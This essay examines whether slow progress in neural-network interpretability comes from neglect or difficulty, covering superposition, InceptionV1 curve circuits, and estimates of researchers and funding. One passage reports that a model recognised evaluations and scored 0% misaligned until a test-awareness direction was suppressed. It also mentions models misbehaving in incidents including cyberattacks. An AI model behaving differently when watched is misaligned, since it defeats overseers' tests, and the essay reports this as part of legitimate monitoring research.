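# Is interpretability research slow because it is neglected or because it is hard?

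## What does it mean to say that interpretability is neglected, or that it is hard?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network. Neural networks are the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and most of what people now call AI. Engineers choose a network's overall shape, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until the outputs are right. This produces a working program but no explanation of how it works. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own creations.

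Researchers have worked on interpretability for more than a decade, but no one has a complete account of how any large model works. This may be because too few people tried, because the problem is very hard, or because plenty of people tried in the wrong way. The reason matters because more money would help in one case and do nothing in another. But people who argue about it often mean different things by "neglected", "hard" and even "explained".

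### Neurons, weights and circuits

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

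The multipliers w are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The neuron's activation is its output on a particular input, so it changes with each new picture or sentence.

InceptionV1, a vision model that sorts photographs into categories, has a neuron that detects cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that it responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. To illustrate how that could work with invented numbers, suppose wheels have a weight of 1.5, windows 1.0 and grass −0.5, and the constant is −0.6. A patch with wheels at 0.8, windows at 0.5 and grass at 0.9 yields 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.6 = 0.65, and the neuron fires. Without the wheels, the total is −0.55, so the output is zero.

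"Wheel", "window" and "car" are features here, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. A feature may have its own neuron, or it may correspond to a direction, which is a particular weighted mix of many neurons in a layer. The concept is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several working definitions of a feature but does not commit to any, on the ground that a field can fix its definitions too early.

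A circuit is a set of features, connected by weights, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example detects curves. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that each respond to a curve in one orientation and together cover the full circle. Each takes its input mainly from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues could see from the weights how the later neurons detect curves. The positive weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation are laid out in the shape of the curve. At every point along the curve, early detectors with a similar orientation raise the later neuron's activation, and those with the opposite orientation lower it.

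Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network runs from the numbers inside it. Its practitioners call this reverse engineering, which means learning how a finished system works, without having its design, well enough to predict, change or rebuild it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into steps. The researcher decomposes the network into parts, describes what each part does, and then validates the description. For the curve detectors, the validation went unusually far. The team set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original. Even so, they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and they could not rule out that some rare stimulus other than curves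 also makes the neurons fire.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron stood for only one thing, reverse engineering a network would be long but routine work. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images that researchers generated to excite it as strongly as possible show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons ambiguous. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations between them, and there is no way to distinguish them from the weight alone.

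The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a deliberately tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but when each was usually absent, it began to store extra features along directions that were no longer at right angles.

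A small example shows why superposition works and when it fails. Suppose a model represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 each, and those for the far two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero, as a neuron does, leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. But if two features are active with an inactive one between them, each active feature reads only 0.19 (1 − 0.81), while the inactive one reads 0.62 (0.31 from each side). The same subtraction then removes both active features and leaves the inactive one. Superposition therefore works only where features seldom occur together, and anyone who inspects the neurons one at a time sees mixtures of features.

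Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks. Superposition and polysemanticity are also easy to confuse. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons with more than one meaning (polysemantic neurons). But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer of two neurons has two features, each lying along a diagonal, both neurons are polysemantic even though there are no more features than neurons. So researchers observe polysemantic neurons, while superposition is a theory about them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata now rejects that theory for the vision model that inspired it.

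### What would count as an explanation?

The most demanding goal is to explain a network fully. Chris Olah, who led interpretability work at OpenAI when *Zoom In* appeared, compared this to running a compiler backwards, turning the network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. To test faithfulness, one of Olah's colleagues suggested checking whether the code could replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

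People disagree about whether that goal can be reached. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from inside OpenAI's interpretability team, defends full understanding as the right target but allows that it might not be possible. A commenter replied that no human can hold in mind all the detail that a large model has absorbed from the world. The commenter argued that the weaker goal of being able to answer any one question, given enough time, has a similar problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would change it. If the commenter is right, it is a mistake to fault research on full explanation for being slow, because no human could reach that goal at any speed.

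A more modest goal is to explain one behaviour at a time. The researcher looks for a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and tests it by overwriting all activations outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour survives. This approach has had some successes. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes circuits small enough that a person can often understand one fully with a day's work, although these come from models that the researchers trained specially to be simple. But the same essay says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far. And because nobody has a list of everything a model does, explaining more behaviours does not necessarily bring full explanation any closer.

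Another goal is a readout, meaning a view of the model's internal state that is good enough to catch problems. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggested a rough standard in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to get by if other safety methods fill the gaps. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case in which a useful result required little understanding. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, which was suspicious because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition, then subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate rose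 to about 8%. This at least partly repaired the test, even though the researchers had a highly incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model.

What "slow" means depends on the goal. If the goal is to explain networks fully, it means that the field still has an enormous distance to go. If the goal is to explain single behaviours, it means that each circuit takes too many hours to work out. If the goal is to monitor models, it means that research moves more slowly than the models change, so the difficulty lies partly in meeting a deadline. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks and towards work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.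 Changing the goal like this can make a field look faster even if nobody works any differently.

### What would ten times the effort do?

Interpretability research is slow because of neglect if ten times the people, money, computing power and hours would end the slowness, and because of intrinsic difficulty if no amount of these would. Misdirected effort looks like intrinsic difficulty because more of the same work doesn't fix it either, but a change of method would.

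Google DeepMind's team describes its own work as an example of misdirected effort. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The team measured its progress by how closely the dictionary could reconstruct the original activations. It later judged that it would have learned much more by trying the tool on practical tasks, where it proved good at finding unexpected things but disappointing at much else. With ten times the staff and the same measure of progress, the team would presumably have produced much better reconstructions, but would not necessarily have learned much more.

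A simple formula makes these distinctions sharper:

rate of progress = effort^λ / difficulty

The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, each additional person adds less, because people duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results, or arrive after the easy parts are done. Some steps also take time no matter how many people work on them. Olah recalled needing about two years to digest DeepDream, an early technique for making a network's features visible, before he saw how to use it as a scientific tool. The table applies the formula to a job that would take thirty years at the present rate.

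| λ | Rate with 10 times the effort | Thirty-year job then takes | Effort needed to double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 3 years | 2 times |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 times | about 9.5 years | 4 times |
| 0.1 | about 1.26 times | about 24 years | 1,024 times |

A job can be hard because the divisor is large, as with a catalogue of a million entries. If λ is near 1, such a job only needs more money, and slow progress on it counts as neglect. Distill, the online journal that published the work on InceptionV1's circuits, made a claim about this kind of difficulty when it called the network's roughly 10,000 neurons a number that a group effort could attack. A job can also be hard because λ is close to zero, in which case a crowd gets through it hardly faster than a handful of people and more money does little to help. Someone who says that interpretability is slow because networks are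 complicated could mean either kind of difficulty.

Misdirected work lowers the effort term in the formula. If only a tenth of the work goes into a method that can succeed, only that tenth belongs in the numerator. Newcomers tend to learn the prevailing method, and if that method cannot succeed and all of them learn it, the useful effort stays the same while the field grows. An observer would see that budgets rise while results don't improve, and might well conclude that λ is tiny.

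The formula is crude. Nobody has measured λ for interpretability, λ may change as a field grows, and one new instrument can suddenly reduce the difficulty. But the formula is good enough to show that no single percentage of the slowness can be attributed to neglect or to difficulty. The causes multiply, and a product has no unique division into shares, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to width and a part due to height. Suppose another field has ten times the effort and a tenth of the difficulty, and λ is 1, so that it advances 100 times as fast. If interpretability gets the missing effort first, its rate rises from 1 to 10, a gain of 9 out of the 99 that separate the fields, so neglect accounts for 9% of the gap. If the difficulty is reduced first, adding the effort then raises the rate from 10 to 100, and neglect accounts for 91%. Taking logarithms turns the product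 into a sum and splits the gap evenly, but a different comparison field would give different shares.

The question of what more effort would achieve has an answer, though it may be different for fully explaining a model, explaining single circuits, and monitoring.

### Olah's argument from 2019

The debate took much of its present form in November 2019, when *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), set out Olah's reasons for thinking that very strong interpretability was possible at all. Olah reasoned that networks seem to learn meaningful features, and that anybody willing to put in the effort could understand them, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. He also thought that many easy results remained to be found because researchers in machine learning earned jobs and prestige by beating benchmarks, which amounts to saying that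 interpretability was neglected.

In the comments on the post, Olah answered the common objection that, despite the progress on vision models, some other kind of model will be different. The candidates included language models, models without visual features, recurrent models (whose outputs feed back in as inputs), reinforcement learning models, models that plan, and very large models. Olah thought the worry was reasonable, more so for some of these than for others. But Olah replied that in 2013 nobody had expected this much progress on vision models either, and many had thought it was impossible to really understand them, so people who now pointed to the next kind of model risked changing the standard after progress had been made.

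This is a good argument against confident pessimism. Those who called vision models inscrutable had mostly not tried to interpret them, and their forecast was wrong. The argument is weaker evidence about how much progress additional effort brings. Olah recalls about three early years spent largely on false starts, such as visualising very small networks, and he credits exceptional collaborators and supportive employers for what came later. That history includes misdirected effort as well as neglect. The achievement was also partial. Four months afterwards, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only scratched the surface of a single vision model.

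Olah also suggested that the difficulty of interpreting models rises and falls as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Better models then become clearer again. For example, InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker vision model. The trend might continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay clear but grow alien to people. If this is right, the divisor in the formula can shrink for a while as models improve, and the objection from size is somewhat weaker. In 2019 this was a conjecture supported by a few vision models.

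Another participant in evhub's discussion noticed how differently people interpreted their own early results. Olah had made progress and saw no reason in principle why it should stop, while Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who had worked on making machine learning understandable, had made little and saw no reason to expect that to change. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, held that a few failed attempts are very weak evidence, since problems that seem hopeless at first often prove tractable after ten years of work. This fits the formula, because a small group that gets nowhere would see much the same results whether the job was too big for it, the returns to effort were poor or the method was wrong.

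### Where evidence could come from

Distinguishing neglect from difficulty requires records of what happened when people did the work. One kind of record compares coverage, the share of a system that somebody has explained, with the hours spent explaining it. *Zoom In* reports thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons by 2020, which makes InceptionV1 a natural place to begin. Coverage per hour indicates how big the job is, provided that one states the unit, since a share of neurons is not the same as a share of weights or behaviours.

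We can estimate λ roughly by checking whether results in interpretability have grown with effort, which has increased a great deal since 2019. This comparison is confounded because the field moved from vision models to much larger language models during the same years, so the difficulty changed along with the effort.

People have reverse engineered machines, software and living things they had not designed, sometimes with far more labour than interpretability has ever had. One case is the study of the brain, from which the alignment researcher Quintin Pope has drawn an argument about neural networks. These cases show what large, sustained efforts achieved elsewhere. How much we can learn from them about neural networks depends on how similar the systems are, and on what investigators could see and change inside each one.

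## How many people and how much money have gone into interpretability?

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who work on interpretability. Most of the available estimates come from volunteers who went through team pages and author lists. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 100 people to more than 500. Together, the available estimates suggest that the field grew from a handful of people in the mid-2010s to a few hundred, who have together done something like a thousand years of full-time work.

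### Headcounts from the mid-2010s to 2026

Amodei, who saw the field begin while working at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, names Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme. The early group had about six people. *Zoom In*, its best-known paper, had six authors in 2020, while *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had 29 in 2025. Author counts are a poor measure of how many people work in a field, and other researchers were also studying the insides of vision models in those years.

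Larger teams followed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and then university groups, nonprofits and other companies entered the field. Some of this growth came from people changing employers. Tom McGrath co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and left Google in March 2024, according to the investment research site Contrary Research. He then helped start Goodfire, which sells tools for examining and altering the inside of AI models. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also works there now.

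The most detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in September 2025, up from his estimate of about 300 in 2022. He guessed the number at each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. An exponential curve fitted to the data for 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year.

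His table lists ten organisations under interpretability, with a total of 122 full-time equivalents. Anthropic has 40, Goodfire 29, the nonprofit Transluce 15, David Bau's group at Northeastern University 12 and the research organisation Timaeus 8. The other five have between 2 and 5 each.

The figures for earlier years are much less reliable, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. A reader who remembered 2015 objected that at most 30 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI then, whereas the graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew linearly to its present size. The table below applies both assumptions to the ten interpretability organisations.

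| Year | Always at 2025 size | Growing steadily from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

The true figures are probably between the two columns. Goodfire did not have 29 people in the year it was founded, and Anthropic started with more than one interpretability researcher. Both columns would be zero for 2020, when Olah's group was studying InceptionV1, because none of the ten organisations existed yet.

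The categories cause errors too. Google DeepMind's 30 people are listed under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety, so their interpretability teams don't appear in the 122. But all 40 of Anthropic's people are listed under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research.

A second estimate comes from the 2025 Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research. It lists 100 to 200 full-time equivalents under *Reverse engineering* and 30 to 60 under *Other interpretability*. Some people, such as Lee Sharkey, appear in both entries, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

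The two entries also give a rough count of publications, listing 30 works on reverse engineering and 17 on other interpretability, or 46 in all because one work appears in both. If 100 to 200 people had produced only the 30 works on reverse engineering, each work would have taken three to seven person-years. That is far too long for a typical paper, so either the catalogue omits much of what the field publishes or the headcount includes many people whose main output is something else.

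### Who is missing from the counts?

Academia is probably the largest omission. McAleese set out to count people at organisations that focus on AI safety, so the count is unlikely to include a professor who studies how language models store facts but never mentions safety. Under reverse engineering, the Shallow Review names Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion and lists work by Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts of Stanford on how language models use their layers. McAleese's table has no row for Belinkov's group, Manning or Potts.

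McAleese's counts may be too low even for the groups that were included. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley replied that it had about 18 technical researchers rather than 10, and that many Chinese groups were absent. Temporary researchers are also easy to miss. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), collected projects from four programmes that train new researchers, and mechanistic interpretability was among the themes. A fellow who spends three months on such a project and then returns to a degree may never appear on a team page.

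Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the estimates for past years. In the 2022 version, he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but in the 2025 version he raised that to more than 100. The reader suggested that people often work on safety for years before anyone counts them, so the true figure for 2025 might be one and a half to two times the published one. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but also that the new assumption of constant size had inflated the figures for the early years. An undercount is therefore plausible, but we can't infer its size from the revisions.

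The only figure for 2026 is weak. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a field guide on a personal website, gives "~500+ researchers" as of February but doesn't explain how they were counted. If 150 people worked on reverse engineering in 2025 and their number grew by 21%, there would be about 180 in 2026. The figure of 500 may be higher because it includes students and academics who spend part of their time on the subject. It is a reasonable upper estimate, but it doesn't show that the field tripled in a year.

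### How many researcher-years is that?

A rough total needs only two numbers. If N people work in a field this year and it has grown by a fraction g every year, then N/(1 + g) people worked in it last year, N/(1 + g)² the year before, and so on. The whole series adds up to

total researcher-years = N × (1 + g) / g

With 150 people now and growth of 21% a year, the total is 150 × 1.21 / 0.21, or about 860 researcher-years. Faster growth would make the total smaller, because fewer people would have worked in the field in earlier years. The next table uses 1,800 hours per researcher-year.

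| People in the latest year | Yearly growth | Implied people five years earlier | Researcher-years so far | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 21% | 58 | 860 | 1.6 million |
| 150 | 50% | 20 | 450 | 0.8 million |
| 150 | 100% | 5 | 300 | 0.5 million |
| 500 | 21% | 193 | 2,900 | 5.2 million |
| 500 | 50% | 66 | 1,500 | 2.7 million |
| 500 | 100% | 16 | 1,000 | 1.8 million |

The middle column helps check the growth rates. If the field had grown 21% a year, 58 people would have been reverse engineering networks full time in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a flagship project of six authors. The 21% is McAleese's rate for AI safety as a whole, and it is too low even for that because his figures for the early years are inflated. If the field had doubled every year, there would have been only five people in 2020, fewer than that one project had. Growth of 50% a year implies about 20 people,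 which seems about right, but that rate is a judgement and nobody has measured it.

If the field had 150 people in 2025 and had grown by 50% a year, it had accumulated 450 researcher-years by the end of 2025. The ten organisations in McAleese's table provide an independent comparison. Based on the years in the earlier table, they total about 410 researcher-years if each was always at its 2025 size, and about 220 if each grew steadily from one person. These totals leave out DeepMind, OpenAI, most of academia and everything before 2021, so 450 for the whole field seems more likely to be too low than too high.

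Another year of 50% growth adds 225 researcher-years for 2026 and brings the total to 675. Increasing that by half to include people the counts miss gives about 1,000 researcher-years, or 1.8 million hours. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It also covers only human work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

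If the field has grown 50% a year, more than half of all the work ever done on reverse engineering networks took place in 2025 and 2026, and only about 9% of it before 2021. People have worked on interpretability for more than a decade, but for most of that time there were very few of them, so the decade of research that critics call a failure is mostly a few years of work by a few hundred people. The defense that hardly anyone has tried was accurate in 2019 but is now out of date.

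### What has it cost?

Anthropic advertises a job for an interpretability researcher at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, before equity and bonuses. At the midpoint of $437,500, a thousand researcher-years would cost about $440 million. Doctoral students and the staff of small nonprofits earn far less, so the wage bill for the field's history is probably lower, though equity and computing would add to the cost.

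Philanthropy and government have paid for some interpretability research. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, planned to spend about $40 million on a call for proposals in technical AI safety that included interpretability. The US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million in 2024 for a shared facility, led from Northeastern University, where researchers can examine large open models. Governments have put more people into testing what models can do than into interpretability. The largest group in McAleese's table is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 50 full-time equivalents and is listed under evaluations.

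Private investors have since put in larger sums. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and its *announcing our 50m series a* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, from investors including Salesforce and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The two rounds would pay that midpoint salary for about 460 researcher-years, roughly as many as the whole field had worked by the end of 2025. But Goodfire must also pay for computers, engineers and sales, and it can spread the money over several years.

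OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

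That price is about four times the valuation of nine months earlier, but it reflects only what one buyer thought the company might be worth, not how much effort now goes into interpretability. A purchase would have paid Goodfire's shareholders and would not in itself have added any research.

The two companies settled on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help on interpretability. Some of the field's new money evidently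 comes from customers who want particular problems solved.

### Computing power and access to models

Besides people and money, interpretability research needs models that researchers can run and see inside. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a language model has 60 layers, and that each layer outputs 7,000 two-byte numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). One token then produces 840,000 bytes of activations, and a billion tokens produce 840 terabytes. A student with one graphics card can study a small model, but at this scale just collecting the data is an engineering project. In February 2026 Goodfire published a technical article on how its engineers did this for a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers).

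AI companies use most of their computing power for work other than interpretability. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Interpretability gets only part of that. The share understates the effort because safety research often needs much less computing power than training a leading model. Anthropic made this point itself, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

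Access to models also limits research, and money can't always buy it. Researchers outside a company can prompt its closed models but normally can't read the weights or activations, so most outside work uses models that anyone can download. Some of these come with more than their weights. The American nonprofit Ai2 also publishes the data and code for the later stages of training, and in 2026 Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, which would have been impossible with the weights alone.

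OpenAI's assessment programme gives assessors some access to closed models. According to the announcement, they may get model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. But the programme is brief and narrow. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two researcher-years. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that examines OpenAI's alignment tests rather than the model's internals.

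### In what sense is the field still neglected?

Far fewer people work on interpretability than on building AI. CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American postings for AI development jobs between January 2010 and February 2026. Employers advertise some jobs repeatedly and never fill others, but even if only one posting in a hundred had led to a hire, that would be 16,000 people, more than thirty times the highest count of interpretability researchers. Safety research in general may not be closing the gap. One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that research on AI capabilities grows by 30 to 40% a year, compared with the 21% that McAleese found for technical safety. Interpretability has probably grown faster than either.

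Interpretability research is also small by the standards of big science. The discussion of McAleese's post includes an estimate that the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, involved about 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres. This estimate came from ChatGPT with web search, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at most. If all 3,000 had worked throughout, the total would be about 39,000 researcher-years. If only a third were working on average, the total would still be 13 times the estimate for interpretability.

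Such comparisons don't settle whether the field is too small. The same discussion mentions both the Apollo programme, which involved 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which one person discovered. The genome project's planners could estimate how many people and machines they needed because they knew roughly how many letters of DNA they had to read. Interpretability researchers have no comparable figure for their own task. One participant argued that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another replied that this might be enough, but that assigning too few people would be much worse than assigning too many. That is a sensible reason to spend more on a problem of unknown size, but it doesn't tell us how much faster progress would be.

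By 2026 a good interpretability researcher with a commercial idea could find investors, and the leading companies paid very well. The shortage had shifted from money to senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few people, so AI safety organisations have more junior applicants than they can train. Companies also choose what their researchers work on, so some questions can get very little money even when the field as a whole gets plenty.

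The most ambitious goal, explaining networks fully, may be losing researchers. Anthropic's 40 people are a third of the interpretability researchers in McAleese's table, and their team moved away from this goal during 2026. Lindsey writes that the team has recently invested heavily in investigating why Claude and other models misbehaved in particular incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. If half of the 40 changed their work, the other nine organisations would have to put about a quarter more people on full explanation to make up for it. Some researchers are still pushing for full explanation. Cammarata, for example, wants to study networks neuron by neuron again, with large numbers of AI agents running the experiments.

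## How much of a vision model has been reverse engineered?

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is the vision model that researchers have reverse engineered most thoroughly. It won the 2014 ImageNet classification task (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*), which required programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. By 2020 a small team at OpenAI believed it understood about 30% of the model's neurons well. But the team had rebuilt only a few percent of the neurons by hand, and its best-documented circuit contains less than 1% of the model's weights.

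### From pictures to weights

Olah's team published its results in Distill in 2020 and 2021 as a series called Circuits. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the job into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a researcher can't interpret a weight of 0.8 between two unidentified neurons, just as a programmer can't interpret a line of code in which every variable name has been replaced with question marks.

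To work out what a neuron detects, the team first generated a picture that strongly activates it. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, not just of what correlates with its firing. The team then looked at the photographs that activate the neuron most. One neuron in layer 4b fires for photographs of dogs, so it could be detecting snouts or a certain texture of fur. The generated picture has eyes, a snout and fur arranged roughly as a head, so "dog head" is the better label.

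*Feature Visualization — Appendix* had already presented one of these pictures for every unit from layer 3a to layer 5b, which covers all of the model's main layers except the first three. Olah treats such a picture as a variable name. It is easier to remember than a number and suggests what the neuron does, but that suggestion needs checking.

The team next sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as edge detectors, line detectors, colour contrasts and small circles. A family might consist of a dozen neurons that detect the same thing at different angles or in different colours. The team called these families ad hoc, and some of them categories of convenience. A few neurons were the subject of entire articles, but the team spent only a few minutes on many others. In layer 3b, the last of the five, some neurons seemed to be a step towards detecting parts of animals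 but fired for so many other things that the team couldn't describe them simply.

The weights between two neurons become easier to interpret once we know what both neurons detect. In a vision model of this type, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. A simple example is a neuron that detects the absence of colour. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour switches it off. In effect, it computes "NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …)".

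Another circuit recognises dogs' heads from either side. Over three layers, one set of neurons responds to left-facing heads and a mirror-image set to right-facing heads, and each set inhibits the other. Neurons in the next layer respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have used a cruder method, detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

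A correct account of a circuit should also predict the effects of changing it. When the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The most complete case is a family of ten curve detectors in layer 3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) chose them partly to persuade sceptics. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or cars. Curves are only a modest step beyond edges. They are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

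Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the ten neurons had responded to them. His categories were curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and images with no curve. His labels matched the strongest activations well. But the neuron fires in 11% of all cases, mostly weakly, and those weak activations were often for images he had labelled as having no curve. When the team weighted each case by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

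Some of the other 45% came from mistakes in the labels. After hours of looking at curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The team went back to the images and worked out which earlier neurons had made the curve detector fire. Many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain subtle curves, and the rest may be noise.

Drawings gave cleaner results because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles produced weaker responses than smooth arcs. When the team rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing as the next one started.

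The experiments also produced results that nobody could explain. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the team had several theories but didn't favour any of them. The ten neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations that none of them covered well, though neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations helped fill them.

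In *Curve Circuits* (2021), most of the same researchers explained how the network computes this. The first layer detects edges. The second combines these detectors into ones that respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. The third detects lines and very small curves. Layer 3a combines those into detectors for larger curves, and layer 3b builds the full curve detectors from these. The weights follow the same pattern at every orientation, only rotated, so a single explanation covers the whole family of detectors.

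The researchers tested this account by building a copy of the circuit by hand, using a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The copy's success is strong evidence that they had found an algorithm that works and closely resembles the one in the network. But the copy lacked the original's ability to handle different colours and textures. *Image Model Interpretability*, a later list of open problems, includes how well one can write curve detectors by hand and whether they can include colour.

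### Coverage in neurons and in weights

Labeling a neuron means saying what it responds to. Tracing its mechanism means showing how the weights produce that response, and rebuilding it means writing new weights that do the same job. Each takes much more work than the one before, and published coverage figures often mix the three.

Olah's team put the number of neurons in InceptionV1 at about 10,000, but the outputs of the model's main layers add up to only about 5,800. The larger figure probably includes narrow intermediate layers inside each block, and perhaps some extra classifiers used only during training. The model has about 7 million weights.

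| What counts as explained | Amount | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has generated a picture | All neurons in layers 3a to 5b | 94% of 5,800 neurons |
| The team understood the neuron "quite well" | About 3,000 neurons | 30% of 10,000 neurons |
| The team sorted the neuron into a family | 1,056 neurons | 18% of 5,800 neurons |
| The team rebuilt the neuron by hand | Hundreds of neurons, here taken as 300 | 3% to 5%, depending on the count |
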